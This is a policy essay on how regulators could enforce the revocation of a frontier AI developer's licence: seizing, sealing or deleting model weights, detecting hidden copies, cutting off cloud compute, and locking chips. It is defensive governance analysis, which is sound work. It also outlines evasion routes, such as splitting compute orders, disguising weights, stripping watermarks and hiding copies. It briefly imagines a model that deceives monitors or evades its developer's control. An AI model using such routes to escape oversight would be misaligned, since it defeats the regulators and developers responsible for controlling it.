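A treaty body that licensed AI developers itself would have the same legal position as the Seabed Authority, though the ECB's would serve it better. National courts in the euro area treat the ECB's decisions as law because their countries have accepted that EU law overrides their own. American courts do not treat the decisions of treaty bodies that way. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice that Congress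 had not made part of American law. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that decisions taken by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, were political commitments that it could not enforce.

Congress could pass a law ending an American developer's permission whenever the treaty body revoked its licence. Opponents would argue that the Constitution does not allow Congress to give such power to a foreign body. A safer law would require the American regulator to begin its own proceedings after a revocation, and to accept the treaty body's findings unless the developer disproved them. The developer would keep its right to a hearing in an American court, but the delay could be long.

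The UN Participation Act of 1945 is a partial precedent. It lets the US President carry out sanctions that the UN Security Council imposes, including asset freezes on named companies. The United States and China can veto those sanctions, and they would probably insist on a similar veto over the licences of their own developers. A licensing body subject to those vetoes could discipline a French or Japanese company but not most frontier developers.

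China raises a different problem because it has joined the Law of the Sea Convention but rejected a ruling under it. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal found that China's claims to much of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China declined to take part in the case, called the award void and has not complied. A Chinese developer would stop work if its government told it to, perhaps faster than an American one, which could challenge the order in court. But whether the government gave the order would depend on what it thought of the treaty body's finding.

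### Audited national licences and mutual recognition

A treaty body that only audited national regulators would be in ICAO's position, and its findings would matter only as much as other states chose. Thailand gave way because foreign governments controlled something it needed. The United States and China have already cut many of the ties that could give them similar leverage over each other. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and the United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to Chinese buyers. Neither country could put much pressure on the other's developers by closing its market.

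The pressure would have to come from other states, especially those with large markets or a place in the chip supply chain. Applying it would hurt them too, since businesses in Europe, Japan and India use American models, and a ban on all of those models would hurt the customers most. Following ICAO's practice of publishing concerns about a whole state would make this problem worse. An AI auditor could instead report that a government had failed to act against one named developer. Other states could then refuse that developer's products while their businesses bought from its rivals, much as the EU barred one Pakistani airline.

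Mutual recognition would work best if regulators could still refuse a single company. Foreign airlines, for example, need a safety authorisation from the EU's aviation regulator as well as a certificate from their own government. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer with an American licence would still need permission to sell in Europe, and European officials could withdraw that permission without a vote in a treaty body.

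The sanction would restrict only the developer's sales. A company barred from Europe would lose revenue but could keep training more capable models in Texas. Other states could stop training in the United States or China only with the help of that country's government or control over the company's supply of computing power.

All three designs also depend on which states have to join before the agreement takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it is still not in force. The Law of the Sea Convention needed only 60 ratifications from any states, so it came into force in 1994 without the United States, which is now offering TMC a way to bypass it. An AI agreement that waited for both Washington and Beijing might never take effect, but if it started without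 either, a developer could turn to a country outside the agreement.

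## Model weights after revocation

Even if every government agreed to enforce a revocation, the company would still have its model files. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 27 minutes. Developers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes and copies in under seven minutes.

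Revoking a licence takes much longer than copying model weights. If a regulator gave 30 days' notice of a hearing, a company that needed 27 minutes per copy over a single connection could make about 1,600 copies before the hearing opened. The caps on outgoing data that RAND recommends would slow a thief, but they would not stop the company, because it controls the caps.

### Where the copies are

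A developer holds many copies of its model. During training it saves the state of the run every few hours, so that a hardware failure does not waste the work, and it keeps some of these checkpoints for research. It also keeps backups, often in another building. Once the model is in service, each group of chips that answers requests holds all the weights in memory. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and would more likely run on 16, in two servers of eight. At 16 chips per copy, a fleet of 100,000 would hold about 6,250 copies. Cutting the power erases the copies in memory, but not those on the drives from which the servers load the weights.

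Other organisations also have copies of developers' model weights. Amazon and Google, for example, run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. Most customers don't receive weights, because they send requests to the developer's or a cloud company's servers. But some developers install models on the machines of customers who are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. Some companies also publish the weights of certain models for anyone to download.

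A licence could require the developer to keep a register of every stored copy, with its location and the person responsible for it. Inspectors could check the register against the drives while relations were still good. Without a register, the regulator would have to ask the company for a list at revocation, when the company would have most reason to omit copies. Under an international licence, each government could also use the register to find the copies on its territory. Governments would have to secure all the copies at about the same time, because staff at one data centre could warn those at another, who could make a new copy within half an hour.

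### How nuclear law deals with the material

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets out the grounds for revocation, also covers the plant's fuel. When it revokes a licence, the NRC may immediately retake all the "special nuclear material" (plutonium and enriched uranium) that the company holds. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, it may take the material before the usual hearings, or enter the plant and operate it, according to the U.S. Code. Congress wrote "retake" because until 1964 the US government owned all such material and only let companies use it.

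Because model weights can be copied, the power to act before a hearing is more useful in regulating AI than the power to seize. The regulator could secure every registered copy before the company had time to make more.

Most reactors close without a revocation, and their owners keep a licence. A possession-only licence lets the holder possess nuclear material but not use it or operate a plant (NRC, *Possession-only license*). eCFR's *Termination of license* requires an owner who decides to close a reactor permanently to certify this to the NRC within 30 days, and to certify again once the fuel is out of the reactor vessel. The licence then no longer permits operation. A final order to shut down permanently has the same effect, so the NRC can end a company's right to run a reactor without ending its duties.

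The owner normally has up to 60 years to dismantle the plant. Every year it must report how much money it has set aside for the work and make up any shortfall, and it must report separately on the money for looking after the used fuel. The licence stays in force past its expiry date, and the owner must keep the fuel safe until the NRC gives written notice that the licence has ended (FindLaw's *Continuation of license*). The NRC does this only after a final radiation survey shows that the site is clean enough.

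In Britain, a company remains responsible for a nuclear site after the regulator revokes its licence. Under section 5 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, reproduced in *Revocation and surrender of licences* (2020), the regulator can direct the company to prevent any risk of injury or damage from radiation on the site until its "period of responsibility" ends. Ignoring a direction is a crime that carries up to two years in prison in England, Wales and Scotland. The period usually ends when the regulator gives written notice that the danger has ceased, or when somebody receives a new licence for the site.

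British law also lets a company surrender its licence unconditionally once it has stopped the licensed work, though ONR says that surrender does not end the period of responsibility either. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) strongly discourages surrender, and Parliament has passed a clause, not yet in force, that is expected to remove the option. ONR also discourages revoking a licence before the period of responsibility ends, because directions give it less control and flexibility than licence conditions do.

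ONR's advice applies directly to AI. If a licensing body revoked a developer's licence outright for poor security, the conditions on security, inspection and incident reports would end with the licence, and the developer would still hold its weights but have fewer duties. The law should instead provide that revocation cancels the permission to train and run frontier models, and leaves the developer with a possession-only licence for as long as it holds any weights.

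The end of that period is harder to define for AI. Radioactivity fades at a known rate, and a surveyor can measure what remains. A model stops adding much danger once anyone can download an equally capable one, which could happen within a few years. But this test does not work for a model that is dangerous because it evades its developer's control, since the release of similar models does not make it safer.

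### Sealing drugs and securing pathogens

American drug law has a useful rule for what happens to a company's stock during appeals. Under the U.S. Code's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* (2021), officials may seal all of a company's controlled drugs when they suspend or revoke its registration. Nobody may dispose of the drugs until the appeals are over. If the company loses, the drugs become the property of the United States.

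The drug law normally gives a company at least 30 days between notice and hearing. But if there is an imminent danger, officials can suspend the registration on the day they begin proceedings, which lets them seal the stock before the company can move it. An AI statute would need to make immediate suspension its ordinary procedure, because weights can be copied so quickly.

The drug law also allows a court to order the sale of perishable drugs and hold the proceeds until the case ends. Model weights also lose commercial value quickly. If a model worth $1 billion lost half its value every six months, it would be worth $125 million after an 18-month appeal. If the model itself was safe, a court could let a licensed company run it for existing customers during the appeal and hold the income until the appeal ended.

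A laboratory that loses its registration to handle a dangerous pathogen must immediately stop using the organism, secure it against theft, loss or release, and follow the government's instructions on what to do with it, which could mean handing it to another laboratory or destroying it. eCFR's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* sets out these duties for plant diseases, and FindLaw reproduces the same duties for human ones. The revocation stays in effect during an appeal. These rules assume that the laboratory will cooperate. Its inspectors face the same difficulty as an AI inspector, because a laboratory can grow more of an organism from a small sample.

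### Four things to do with the weights

A licensing body could leave the weights with the company, seal them, move them or delete them.

| Option | What it needs | How it fails | Could a court reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued custody | Guards, money and inspectors at the company | The company runs the model in secret, or thieves take it | Yes |
| Sealing or escrow | Encryption, and a key that no one party holds | An unencrypted copy survives somewhere else | Yes |
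| Transfer | A recipient that can guard the weights | The danger moves, or the recipient gains too much | Only partly |
| Deletion | A complete list of copies | A hidden copy survives, and evidence is lost | No |

#### Continued custody

Custody is the easiest option to start because nothing has to be moved. The company would keep the weights at whatever security level its licence had required, on listed machines cut off from its other computers. The weights are of little use without chips, but a company that still had its data centres would have plenty of them.

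Guarding the weights costs money, and a company that has lost its licence has lost much of its income. If the work takes 40 security staff at $500,000 a year each, five years would cost $100 million. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue but possibly out of reach for one in liquidation. Reactor owners build up a fund for closure while the plant still earns money, and a licence could require AI developers to build up a fund for guarding their weights in the same way.

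Custody also makes little sense if the company lost its licence because it could not keep thieves out or had lied to inspectors. The regulator would then have to put its own staff in charge of the machines or choose another option.

#### Sealing and escrow

To seal a model, technicians would encrypt the weights and erase the unencrypted copies. They would then split the key into, say, five shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three shares can rebuild the key, but two reveal nothing about it. The company, the regulator, a court, a treaty secretariat and another government could each hold one share, so neither the company nor any government could open the file alone.

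The people who seal the file must first check that it contains the right model. An inspector could compare the model's fingerprint with the one taken while the licence was in force, or run a few hundred test questions on the model before it is encrypted. The key is much easier to steal than the weights because it is only 32 bytes long, so a tamper-resistant device should create and split the key without displaying it.

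A seal on a drive holding model weights would not show that a company was running a copy from another drive. Seals on nuclear fuel are more useful because the fuel cannot be copied. Under a 1994 agreement between North Korea and the United States, the IAEA monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, covered the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The seals did not prevent this, but the world knew within days because North Korea had no other rods to use.

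#### Transfer

Moving the weights to another licensed company would keep hospitals and other customers supplied. When a British nuclear site changes operator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation cancels the old licence and grants the new one at the same moment, so that somebody is always responsible. It expects the new operator to keep most of the staff, at least at first, because they know the plant. The engineers who understand a model's faults would be just as valuable to its new operator.

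Few companies could take over a frontier model, and all of them compete with the one that lost its licence. The recipient would learn its rival's methods from the weights, and a court that later overturned the revocation could not undo that. Transferring the weights also does not make a dangerous model safer.

A public body might be a more neutral custodian. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book calling for a halt to superintelligence, would create an international agency to monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The agency could demand copies of a model at any stage, including the finished model. The draft requires the agency to keep robust security, which it would need because a collection of models from many countries would be a target for intelligence services.

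If revocation gave a national government a frontier model, its officials would gain from revoking, especially if they wanted the model for military or intelligence work that its developer had refused. The drug law's forfeiture rule gives officials less reason to revoke, because a government has little use for seized pills. An AI statute should bar any public custodian from running the model except for tests that the revocation requires.

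#### Deletion

ControlAI proposes a regulator that could delete the systems of a developer that broke the prohibitions, but its brief does not explain how. Deleting a file normally removes only the record of where it is stored. Overwriting the file is unreliable on solid-state drives, which spread data around to reduce wear and may keep the old version in cells that the computer can't reach. Technicians can instead use the drive's own erase command, which may be faulty, or shred the drive.

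If the developer has always stored its weights encrypted, destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups. This is the best argument for a licence condition that the weights never be written to a drive unencrypted and that the keys stay inside devices that log each use. The regulator could then delete a model in minutes by destroying its keys. The condition would not help if an employee had already copied the unencrypted weights out of a server's memory.

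The weights should not be deleted until the appeals are over, unless the model is so dangerous that even a sealed copy is too great a risk. If they were deleted earlier, a company that won its appeal would have to train the model again. Deletion also would not stop a company that lost from retraining the model if it still had its data, code and staff.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would preserve access to current AI, so it would mostly leave existing models alone. But the annotated treaty draft would treat any new training of an older model as "post-training" and cap it at 10^23 operations. A licensing body could set a similar cap for a company whose models it had judged safe to keep, since further training can make an old model much more capable.

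### What American deletion orders have required

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built with data the companies had misused. The models were far smaller than a frontier developer's, and the FTC was concerned with privacy, but these orders are the closest thing to a legal practice of deleting AI models.

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, to destroy the data it had obtained on tens of millions of Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data. The company had gone bankrupt the year before and did not contest the case. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

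Everalbum is the most instructive case because its order is detailed. The company used pictures from customers of its photo storage app, Ever, to develop face recognition software. The Federal Trade Commission's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The company had to send a statement sworn under penalty of perjury for each deletion.

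Under the Everalbum order, the FTC can demand records within ten days, interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk, and pose as a customer, but the order does not provide for a technician to inspect the company's drives. The company must report a bankruptcy filing within 14 days, and the order binds whoever takes over the business. Everalbum could keep anything that a court, law or government agency required it to keep, but it had to list what it kept and why, and delete it within 30 days of the requirement ending.

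The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. On 26 February 2024, a federal judge approved an order against the company (Federal Trade Commission). Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and direct other companies that held copies to do the same, according to the Federal Trade Commission's announcement. It had 45 days to delete its own images and 60 days to find and instruct everyone who had received them, HIPAA Journal reported. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled.

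The Cambridge Analytica case showed that a company's certificate of destruction can be unreliable. Facebook learned in 2015 that the consultancy had Facebook users' data, demanded its destruction, and received a certificate that the company had complied. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that copies still existed and that it had seen some of the data. Certification to the FTC should work better because a false statement to the agency can lead to prison, while one to Facebook risked a lawsuit. The threat of prison works best on executives who expect to stay in the country and in business.

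None of these companies depended on the model it was ordered to delete in the way a frontier developer would. A frontier developer's best model would have cost far more to train than the fines in most of these cases. An order to delete such a model would therefore need the sworn statement, preferably from both the chief executive and the engineers who carried out the deletion, and some technical evidence.

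### Proving that a copy is gone

Computer scientists can prove that a particular machine no longer holds a file. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method for small devices, which an inspector could adapt to a server:

1. The inspector disconnects the server from every other machine.
2. The inspector sends it enough random data to fill all its storage.
3. The server calculates a short code from everything it now holds, using a key that arrives at the very end.
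4. The inspector, who knows the random data, calculates the same code and compares the two.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a server that returns the right code must have stored all of it and has no room left for the weights. A server with 30 terabytes of drives would take about 6 hours and 40 minutes to fill at 10 gigabits a second, and an inspector could fill thousands at once. The inspector must know each machine's true capacity and make sure it can't pass the data to another machine with more storage.

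The proof covers only the machines the inspector tests, so it would miss a copy on a drive in an employee's desk. Nuclear inspectors have solved a similar problem. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and disclosed them in 1993. To check that it had kept no uranium back, the IAEA used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much the plant should have produced, then compared this with what was left. The same method would not work for model weights, because they can be copied without using up any material, and a record that a company trained a model does not show how many copies exist.

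An inspector has to look for evidence that the weights were copied. Access logs show who opened the files, network records show large transfers, and a register of drives shows whether any are missing. Staff can describe any backup that someone made in a hurry. Rewarding people who report a hidden copy, and protecting them from dismissal, might be more effective than any of these, because hiding a model and using it usually takes several people.

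### Detecting a hidden copy in use

A company that hides a model presumably means to use it, and using it may reveal it. If the company sells access under another name, investigators can question the service and compare its answers with those of the revoked model. The comparison has to be statistical, because a model often answers the same question in different words. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published such a test in 2024. They compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. For 11 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain, so those services were probably running altered models.

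A regulator would use the test the other way round, to look for a suspicious match. It would need to compare the suspect model with a sealed copy of the revoked model or a large store of its answers. If both had been deleted, the regulator could not run the test.

A developer can also watermark a model by training it to give a peculiar answer to a few secret questions. Yossi Adi and colleagues demonstrated this for image classifiers in 2018, and others have since done it for language models. The licence could require such a watermark in every frontier model, with the questions known only to the regulator. A company that knew about the watermark could try to train it away, and other researchers have removed such marks.

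If inspectors find a suspicious file, they can compare its weights directly with the original model's. Further training usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so the resemblance would be plain, whereas a fingerprint would no longer match if the company had altered the weights at all. A company could disguise the file by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without changing the model's answers, but analysts can often work out the original order.

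These methods don't work if the company uses the model only internally, to write code or help train a successor, because nobody outside would see its answers. The regulator would have to look for the computing power that runs the model instead.

### Smaller models made from the larger one

A developer can make a small model from a large one by training it on the large model's answers, a process called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek published six such models in January 2025, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, alongside its large R1 model. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, fits on a memory stick and copies in 11 seconds at 10 gigabits a second. A distilled model of that size would be less capable than the original but could keep much of a particular skill.

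An order that mentioned only the original weights would miss smaller models trained on the original's outputs. The order against Everalbum would have reached them, because it covered everything developed even in part with the forbidden data. But that wording would cover too much if applied to a frontier model. Developers use their models to write code, sort training data and grade other models' answers, so nearly everything a company built after its flagship model would be "in part" its product. The FRONTIER Act has a better test. It would extend emergency orders to later models trained substantially on a restricted model's outputs, although lawyers would argue over "substantially". A regulator could also test the smaller model for the capability that made the original dangerous, and exempt it if it lacked that capability.

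Customers may also have distilled their own models from the developer's, sometimes with permission. Customers who did this in good faith have a stronger claim to keep the result, and there could be thousands of them. The regulator would probably have to pursue only those whose models had the dangerous skill.

### Compensation

Section 186 entitles a company that has lost its licence to "just compensation" for the use of its plant if the NRC operates it, but does not provide for lost profits. During war or national emergency, the NRC can also take back material from companies that have broken no rule, but the government must pay for any damage this causes, according to the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*. The two clauses roughly match the German distinction between a company at fault and one that a government closes for its own reasons.

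Compensation for AI model weights could be very large. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and weights are probably property, as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing secret test data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data the company submitted knowing the government might disclose it. A licence that stated in advance what would happen to the weights on revocation would similarly weaken a later claim.

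The method also affects whether compensation is owed. Under continued custody or sealing, the company keeps its property but can't use it, and American courts are less willing to award compensation for restrictions than for seizures. Transfer to a rival is the hardest to defend without payment. The rival could pay a price set by the court. The money would go to the former developer if the revocation was not its fault, and otherwise towards guarding the developer's remaining models.

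### Keeping copies for study

Destroying a model also destroys the best evidence of what it did. If a model had deceived its monitors, investigators would want to repeat the conditions, examine its internal workings and check whether other companies' models had the same fault. An order to delete everything could also help a developer hide its negligence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights after an incident, and the order against Everalbum let the company keep whatever a court or agency needed.

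Some reasons to keep models still apply after an investigation. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. A regulator could avoid overriding this promise by requiring a sealed copy of the weights instead of their deletion.

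Smallpox is a useful comparison. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to two sites, which are now in Atlanta and Siberia. Governments planned to destroy the remaining samples too, but have put it off for decades so that scientists can develop tests, vaccines and drugs. The arrangement is stable partly because the United States and Russia each know the other has the virus. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some of which still contained live virus.

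A licensing body could allow one sealed copy of each revoked model and require a fresh approval for every experiment on it. Researchers, like inspectors, would work under managed access. The case for keeping a copy is weakest when the main danger is that someone could steal the model and use it to build a weapon, because investigators can learn most of what they need from its answers before the model is deleted.

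### Weights the public already has

Revocation cannot recall weights that the developer has published. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got some websites to take down copies or links, but the model kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running it on their own computers. Regulators can still make the company stop hosting the files and releasing improved versions, and can press the main hosting sites to remove copies. That would keep the model away from casual users for a while.

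Sealing the company's own copy of a published model would achieve little, so inspectors should focus on unpublished models, starting with versions that lack safeguards. Developers often keep these versions for testing, and a company might leave them out of its list.

Publishing a model's weights has to require separate permission, because no later order can reverse it. A developer licence could allow a company to train a model and sell access to it, but require the licensing body's consent before the weights left the company's control. The body could ask for tests on a version whose safeguards experts had already tried to remove, since some members of the public would try this within days of publication. Companies that publish weights would object that the delay favoured rivals who sell only access, and that outside researchers learn a great deal from open models. Both objections are fair,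 but a short deadline for the decision and an exemption for models no more capable than those already public would address much of the first.

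## Computing power and staff after revocation

A developer that has lost its licence can train another model if it still has chips and people who know how to use them. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them can refuse to serve it. If the developer owns its chips, the licensing body has to find another way to stop their use. The staff are harder to control, because the licence binds their employer and they can resign.

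### Refusing a revoked customer

Banks have to find out who their customers are, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government could then require cloud companies to report high-risk customers and deny service to particular ones. A licensing body could use the same duty to enforce a revocation:

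1. The licensing body keeps a public register of licensed developers and records any revocation the same day.
2. A customer that orders enough chips to train a frontier model proves its identity and names its ultimate owners.
3. The cloud company looks for them in the register and asks what the chips are for.
4. If the customer needs a licence and has none, the cloud company refuses the order.
5. If the licensing body revokes an existing customer's licence, the cloud company closes the account by a deadline, keeps the usage records and confirms that it has done so.

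Cloud companies can close a customer's account more easily than they can find out what the customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates closing accounts as highly feasible, because the companies control their machines and already cut customers off for other reasons.

| What the cloud company has | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
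| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often |
| Billing records: type of chip, hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one large job | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, at a similar cost |
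| Code and data | Which model is running | Cloud companies do not normally look |

A cloud company's billing records set a firm upper limit on how much computing a customer can have done. A customer that rents 5,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, cannot do more than 3.9 × 10^25 operations on them. The company can also recognise a frontier training run fairly well, because such a run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet.

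Automatic classifiers have reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart in a research dataset. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers generated most of that data by running the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. At that rate, a cloud company that classified 1,000 jobs a day would get about 50 wrong.

After a revocation, the identity of the customer matters more than the type of job. A developer with a hidden copy of its model could rent chips under another name and look to the cloud company like any other customer running a model. The order could be small, since a couple of servers can run a model. Customer checks designed to catch frontier training would therefore do little to stop a company from running a model it already has.

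The duty also fails if the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, and is weak if the cloud company is a major investor in the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for cloud companies. A cloud company that could lose its own licence would have good reason to cut off a developer it had invested in.

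### Splitting the work

A developer whose licence has been revoked could split its chip rental into several smaller orders. Suppose it sets up ten companies, and each rents 5,000 chips from a different provider for 90 days. At 35% of full speed, each company's chips do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The ten together do 1.4 × 10^26, but no provider sees anything close to a frontier run.

A developer that has lost its licence could split its orders for compute to stay below a reporting threshold, much as criminals break up large cash deposits. Splitting deposits to avoid a bank's reporting threshold is a crime in the United States even if the money was earned legally, and an AI statute could make it an offence to split orders for compute. Such splitting would be hard to detect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the classification of work divided among several accounts,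 providers or clusters as an unsolved problem. Providers could report each customer's chip-hours to the licensing body, which would add them up by ultimate owner, but the total would be right only if the customers had named their owners truthfully.

Slow connections between data centres have been the best protection against a developer that keeps training on scattered chips after losing its licence. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, and they do this much faster within one data centre than between several. This protection is weakening. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5, which one company trained across several sites, and INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary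 internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so a developer forced to work this way would fall well behind its licensed rivals. But regulators could not rely on slow connections for the whole of a ten-year revocation.

A developer can also place its whole order for computing power in a country where cloud companies have no duty to refuse. Heim and colleagues conclude that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

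### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has recently faced this problem with its export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

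A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions (BIS 2026). It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power.

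The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each and 35% use, 750 chips would take 12 years to complete 10^26 operations. A threshold this low covers many customers who only want to run a model, so a similar one would suit a revoked developer better than one based on frontier training.

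The rule also puts the duty on whoever has the hardware. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes data centre operators that had no part in importing the chips, and American operators abroad are not exempt. An operator that starts serving a covered company years after buying its chips needs a licence for the change of use, so operators have to keep checking their customers. Those that were already providing significant computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

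A licensing body could copy the rule's treatment of missing information, so that neither a data centre nor its supplier gains by leaving questions about customers unanswered. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the supplier can avoid this presumption by resolving the doubt before it goes ahead.

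The rule only partly prevents customers from splitting their computing between data centres to stay below the threshold. It adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It also covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But if two unconnected data centres each sold a customer the equivalent of 700 H100 chips, each would apparently stay below the threshold.

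The rule's legal basis is doubtful. The bureau used to advise that selling computing power as a service was not an export, and it supported the remote access bill that the House passed in January, which WilmerHale notes has not become law. The bureau has also claimed that older rules already made it illegal in some cases to rent chips to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable. A licensing statute should explicitly grant the power to cut off cloud customers and state when the duty begins.

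A revoked developer would be harder to target than the companies this rule covers. The rule identifies customers by the country of their parent company, which rarely changes, but a developer can register a company under a new name within days. The rule applies only to chips that have left the United States, so it would not stop a revoked American developer from renting chips in Texas. By early December it had been in force for less than three weeks, too short to judge whether operators will do the checks properly.

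### Licences built into chips

A developer with its own data centre needs no cloud company's consent. The data centre would be hard to hide, because 100,000 chips might draw about 140 megawatts, including their cooling and other equipment. An inspector could easily tell whether it was running, but not what it was doing. Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for such monitoring. Instead of relying on monitoring, a court could make the developer lease its chips to licensed developers and spend the income on guarding its old models.

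Some researchers would rather build the licence into the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. The chip works only while it holds a valid digital key, which is a message signed by the licensing body. Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, which would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the licensing body.
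2. The licensing body signs the number with a secret code, together with an allowance of work or time, and returns it as a key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public code fixed in its circuits, and adds the allowance to its balance.
4. The balance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old key. After a revocation, the licensing body stops issuing keys. It does not have to send a command to the chips, so the company could not keep them running by disconnecting them from the internet.

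A chip that is allowed to run for a limited time needs a clock that its owner cannot set back. Limiting the amount of computation instead requires only a counter that never runs backwards, but a company that expected to lose its licence could save up unused computation. The licensing body could prevent that by capping how much a company can save.

Petrie's design spreads the lock over about 10,000 small circuits, each controlling something the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them.

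*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all data would pass. This would allow finer rules. The second processor could require a key only for computations above a certain size, or let a model run only on approved machines. It could also block the chip if the owner did not install regular updates, for example every three months. Breaking into the enclosure would erase its secret codes and could permanently disable the chip.

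Much of this exists only on paper, as Ansari's ratings from April 2026 make clear.

| Tool | Stage in April 2026 | Use after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Closing cloud accounts | In use | Stops work on that provider's chips |
| Measuring a data centre's power | In use, for rough estimates | Reveals that the chips are running |
| Paying to unlock features of a chip | Intel has sold this | None directly, but the method is similar |
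| Secure start-up and signed identity in the chip | On sale in Nvidia's H100 | A starting point for keys |
| Locating a chip by how long signals take to reach it | Possible soon, in software | Reveals that chips have moved abroad |
| Tamper-resistant meters and expiring keys | Research and designs | Stops the company's own chips |
| Approval of a training run by several governments | No prototype | Prevents one government from reviving the company |

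Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop mechanisms for locking chips, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Chips sold before the mechanisms were ready would have no lock. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

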